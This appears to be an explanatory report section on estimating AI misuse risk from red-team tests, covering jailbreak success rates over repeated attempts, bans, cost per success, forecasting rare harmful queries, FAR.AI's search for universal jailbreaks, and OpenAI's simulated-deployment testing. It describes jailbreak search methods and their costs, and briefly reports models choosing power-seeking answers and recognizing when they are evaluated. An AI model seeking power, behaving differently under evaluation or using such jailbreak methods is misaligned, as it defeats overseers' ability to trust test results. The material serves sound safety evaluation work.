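In *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), each instance is a whole run, recorded from a simulated robot rather than a language model. The method learns safe behavior from a small set of unsafe recordings and a large unsorted set. A bag is positive if it contains at least one safe recording. If 10% of the unsorted recordings are safe, the any-of-*k* formula gives an 88% chance that a bag of 20 is positive. Burnwal and colleagues use this rule to justify treating the unsorted bags as positive, but they score each bag by the average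 predicted cost of its recordings. The average is less sensitive to a few mislabeled recordings than the maximum would be.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model to find the first mistake in a solution to a math problem. The bag is the whole solution, and each instance is the solution up to a certain reasoning step. An instance is positive if it contains a mistake, so the standard assumption holds exactly. But once a mistake appears, every later instance contains it too, so the last instance alone determines the bag's label. When the researchers used the max rule, their model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave no useful predictions for earlier steps.

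They replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which an instance with predicted probability *p* gets a weight proportional to e^(p/a). A small *a* brings the result close to the maximum, and a large *a* brings it close to the mean. For three instances with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 37%, the maximum is 90%, and the weighted average with *a* = 1 is 52%. Independent attempts don't have this problem, because the last attempt doesn't contain the earlier ones.

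Two other recent methods treat tokens as the instances and use the model's internal state at each one. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) looks for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It combines the internal states and then scores the result once, whereas the earlier method, HaMI, scores each token and then combines the scores. Any-of-*k* testing follows HaMI's order, since the grader marks each attempt before the tester combines the marks.

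In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) use tokens to detect harmful responses from models that handle both images and text. They count a response as harmful when "a sufficient number" of its tokens carry harmful signals, which is closer to the threshold-based assumption than to the standard one. Their classifier learns how much weight to give each token rather than using a fixed number of harmful tokens as the cutoff.

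A tester could use a detector like this to grade repeated attempts. Each response would then be both a bag of tokens and an instance in the task's bag. The two levels can need different rules, because an attacker may need only one harmful response, but a response is seldom harmful just because it contains a suspicious word.

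## How does a score over attempts become an estimate of risk in use?

Risk in use depends on exposure and severity as well as on how often attempts succeed. The simplest way to combine them is a product:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each one succeeds × average harm per success

An any-of-k score can supply the middle factor for people who make *k* attempts at requests like the tested ones, provided nobody stops them. The number of people is usually much less certain. If it could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, that range affects the estimate far more than whether the any-of-k score is 20% or 30%. Multiplying separate averages also gives too low an estimate if the few people who could use a dangerous answer are the most likely to get it.

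### Expected events and the chance of at least one

The chance of at least one event is not very informative when people use a model very often, as in the earlier example of two models that insult users. For instance, if 1 in every 100,000 uses causes harm, the expected number of harmful events over 10 million uses is 100, and at least one is practically certain.

For very rare events, the expected number of events and the chance of at least one are nearly equal. If the expected number is 0.01, the chance of at least one is just under 1%, so either measure can be used for a rare disaster.

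We can add up the expected number of events across attempts even if the events are linked, but the chance of at least one event depends on how they are linked. If we expect one event and events are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one. If events always come in groups of 50, because somebody posts a working attack and 49 others copy it, the same expected number means about a 2% chance of at least one. A developer preparing for emergencies would want to know which case is closer to the truth.

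### The effect of bans

The earlier formula for bans covered a fixed number of attempts, and without that limit it becomes simpler. Let *p* be the success rate per attempt and *d* the chance that a failure leads to a ban. Someone who never gives up either succeeds now, or fails, avoids a ban and is back where they started. Their chance *S* of eventually succeeding therefore satisfies

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

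and solving for *S* gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Without bans, *S*, the chance of eventual success, is 100% for any success rate above zero. With bans, *S* is the chance that a success comes before a ban, which is close to *p*/*d* when the success rate *p* is much smaller than the chance of a ban *d*. Doubling *d* then reduces *S* about as much as halving *p*.

Suppose 10,000 people each want an answthat the model gives on 0.1% of attempts. With a 2% chance of a ban after each failure, *S* is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02), or 4.8%. The table shows how many of the 10,000 we expect to succeed if they give up after a set number of attempts.

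| Attempts before giving up | Successes without bans | Successes with bans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 91 |
| 100 | 952 | 419 |
| 1,000 | 6,323 | 477 |

Bans stop most persistent people but barely affect those who would soon have given up anyway. If one in 50 of the people who succeed could do serious harm with the answer, we should expect about 2 harmful events with bans in the first row and about 10 in the last.

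The formula assumes that every request has the same success rate. If 1% of requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the rest never succeed, the average success rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of eventual success is only 0.8%. The formula also ignores what happens after a success, when a provider may still notice the conversation and alert someone.

A person banned from one model can also try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attacker who tries one model after another until they give up, get caught or find a weak one. If an attacker has a 5% chance of success with each of three models and a 60% chance with a fourth, their overall chance is 66%, assuming the outcomes are independent. Cutting the 5% to 1% on all three stronger models lowers the overall chance only to 61%.

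### How much harm follows a success

Severity is hard to express as a number, so some schemes use ratings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a framework that rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from 0 to 3 on each of four scales. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, two scales measure severity (how much ability an attacker gains, and over how wide a range of tasks) and two measure likelihood (how easy the jailbreak is to find and to use). The draft is open for comments until December 21, and the group advises against relying on it before then.

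The framework adds the scores, but expected harm is the product of the factors they represent. Adding can work if each extra point stands for a fixed multiple, such as ten times as much harm or ten times as many users, because multiplying quantities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Adding fails when one factor is zero, since a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new causes no extra harm, however easy it is to use. The draft deals with this by limiting the other scores according to the attacker's gain in ability.

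### Many different queries

In real use, people rarely repeat one prompt word for word. They send many different queries, each with its own success rate, whereas repeated attempts at one task all have the same rate. If the queries are independent draws from one source with a mean success rate *m*, and each is attempted once, the chance that at least one of *n* queries succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)^n. For a given *m*, variation in success rates between queries doesn't lower this chance, although it would if an attacker could only retry a single task drawn from that source.

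Estimating risk is difficult because a few queries can account for nearly all of the mean success rate. Suppose one query in 10,000 works half the time and the others never work. Sending one randomly chosen query 100,000 times has a 0.01% chance of succeeding at least once, while sending 100,000 different queries has a 99.3% chance. A test of 1,000 queries would miss all the working ones about 90% of the time.

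Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the most dangerous queries from a small test. (Forecasts for more attempts at the same tasks, discussed earlier, are a different problem.) They call a query's per-attempt success rate its *elicitation probability*. From this they define three kinds of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries.
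- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one success when each of *n* queries gets one attempt.

All three depend on the top end of the distribution, most of which a small test doesn't reach. The method starts by converting each elicitation probability *p* to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

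It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the line has slope *a* (a negative number) and intercept *b*, the score that only one query in *n* reaches satisfies

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Solving for ψ and converting back gives the forecast, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, if the top query in 100 has a success rate of 10⁻⁴ and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻³, the size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, and the forecast multiplies it by three-quarters again for each further tenfold increase.

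| Number of queries | Highest success rate | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

The justification comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces this straight line. Jones and colleagues argue, by analogy with how models improve during training, that the Gumbel type is plausible here, but they don't prove it.

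### How good were the forecasts?

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. Most of the experiments used the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, instead of sampling answers, to save computation. The tested models, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their safety training.

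The tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 47, compared with 235 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer looking at one forecast can't tell whether it is close or far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

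Forecasts of behavior frequency missed by a factor of 6 to 7 on average. The simpler method missed by factors of 2,000 to 11,000, because a small error in the height of the tail becomes a large error in how many queries exceed a threshold. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 missed by a factor of about 20. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query worked often.

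In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real test, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained the key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest rate in the small test. When every query in the small test had a rate below 50% but at least one in the larger set exceeded 50%, the forecast predicted this three times out of four. An answer can contain the key word without being useful, though, and these forecasts covered at most a hundredfold increase in queries.

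They also applied the method to misbehavior without an attacker. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The method's estimates were off by about 15% on average, or 55% when no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one. A model's multiple-choice answers may have little to do with what it does as an agent.

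The forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who learns from refusals breaks that assumption, and so do users who find new things to do with the model. Because the line is fitted to ten queries, one unusual query can change its slope. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude and suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to billions would span six orders of magnitude, and their errors for aggregate risk already grew with distance in the range they tested.

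### What does a success cost?

Some attackers can keep trying for as long as they can pay. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the *expected cost per success*, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
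| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

A cost of $224 sounds less reassuring than a success rate of 1.7%. The second challenge looks easier by success rate but costs four times as much. Cost can also show progress that success rates miss. If a model becomes a hundred times cheaper to run, the cost of a $100,000 attack falls to $1,000, even with no change in the success rate.

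Almost all of the $965 is spent on failed attempts, which run until they reach a limit. Each success comes with an average of 23 failures, which cost nearly $42 each. If an attacker could stop every attempt at $10 without losing any successes, the expected cost would be about $240. The measure therefore depends heavily on when the tester stops an attempt, and Irregular suggests basing that limit on what relevant attackers could afford.

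An expected cost is also only an average. An attacker with $224 to spend on the first challenge would fail more than a third of the time, and would need about $670 for a 95% chance of success. The estimate is uncertain when it is based on few successes. One success in 24 attempts would give the second challenge's rate of 4.16%, but would also be consistent with expected costs from about $190 to $38,000.

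When no attempt succeeds, the formula gives no estimate. Irregular recommends stating how much the tester spent before stopping, since failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence than failure after $2. By the rule of three, if every attempt costs about the same, the expected cost per success is probably at least a third of what the tester spent, which is about $3,300 in the first case and 67 cents in the second. Irregular also treats zero successes as a sign of a likely limit to the model's ability, which seems too strong a conclusion from a test that cost $2.

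Cost per success suits attackers who can try many targets and lose little by failing. Irregular excludes the skilled group that goes after one well-defended target, where a failure can alert the defenders or close off the route. But failures can cost money even for less careful attackers. If each attempt costs *c* and each ban means paying *A* for a new account, the expected cost per success becomes

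(c + (1 − p)dA) / p

At $1 per attempt and a 1% success rate, a success costs $100 on average. If each failure also carries a 10% chance of a ban and a replacement account costs $50, the average rises to $595. These figures are too low to the extent that they leave out the attacker's time and the cost of recognizing a success. They can also become too high, because model prices fall quickly, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts as well as dollars.

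### The price of breaking safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI applied a similar idea to safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single reusable attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking. The researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four models. They spent an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

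An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so an appendix estimates the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on 103, which is enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. The choice of attacker matters a great deal, as seen in the figures for Grok 4.5 on hacking requests.

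| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $24 |
| First jailbreak, with a quick test before the full one | $206 |
| First jailbreak, with the full test for every candidate | $954 |

Timm and colleagues report that changing the method doesn't change the ranking of the models, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

The correction for near-duplicates is questionable. It raises the estimated effort of finding a successful attack when the successes are variations on one idea, but someone who tries candidates in random order finds one of ten similar successes as quickly as one of ten unrelated ones. Similarity matters more when a developer responds, because a single fix could block all ten similar attacks.

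For models where no universal jailbreak was found, the appendix uses the rule of three to estimate, with 95% confidence, that finding one would cost more than $14,200. This is a lower bound on the average cost, although the report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500. The bound also covers only random search through this collection of attacks. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations worked, compared with 385 of 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The hand-picked combinations were therefore about twelve times as likely to work, but the price doesn't include the tester's time. Neither search found a combination that worked on Fable 5 or Sol.

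Grading errors may have hidden some jailbreaks. Compared with human reviewers, the automatic grader counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every biology attack, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. This could partly explain why the cost table lists no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. But the misses can't be spread that evenly across attacks, because ten attacks passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

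FAR.AI's announcement overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. The technical report counts an attack if it is universal in any one of five domains, and it reports finding none in biology. The $58 figure also omits several things needed to estimate risk in use. It doesn't account for bans, and the graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct or would help anyone do harm.

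### Estimating misbehavior from simulated use

Unlike outside testers, developers can see how people use their models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. A grader then counts how often the new replies show each kind of misbehavior. This estimates the mean rate of each kind under ordinary use, which is needed to calculate the expected number of events.

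OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its estimates with the rates it saw after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior in advance. Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around a factor of 10. A predicted rate of 10 in 100,000 means 1,000 events over 10 million messages. If that prediction were off by a factor of 1.5, the true number would be about 670 or 1,500, and if it were off by a factor of 10, the true number would be 100 or 10,000. Most of the large errors came from imperfect simulation, such as web searches that return different results the second time. Fewer came from changes in what users asked.

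The method can't reliably measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. Outside testers with less data can miss behaviors that are more common than this. In a related study with 100,000 public chatbot conversations, OpenAI calculated that a behavior needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Over 10 million uses, that rate would produce 300 events.

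OpenAI has since used simulation for agents. Another model stands in for the files, websites and other tools, so the agent can't damage anything real. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, its programming agent. In more than 54,000 simulated tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

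Knowing that one model had half as many flags as another isn't enough to estimate how many events to expect, which requires the actual rate. The counts are also needed to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. If two models were equally likely to misbehave, a split as uneven as 20 flags to 10 would occur about 10% of the time, while one as uneven as 200 to 100 would almost never occur. Behavior that occurs less than once in 18,000 tasks could easily be missing from a sample of this size. OpenAI's employees may also give an agent different work and different access than the public does.

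Simulated use is also informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. In OpenAI's earlier study, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, so it apparently couldn't tell them apart. That check needs to be repeated for each new model. The November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but more signs that the model recognizes when it is being evaluated.
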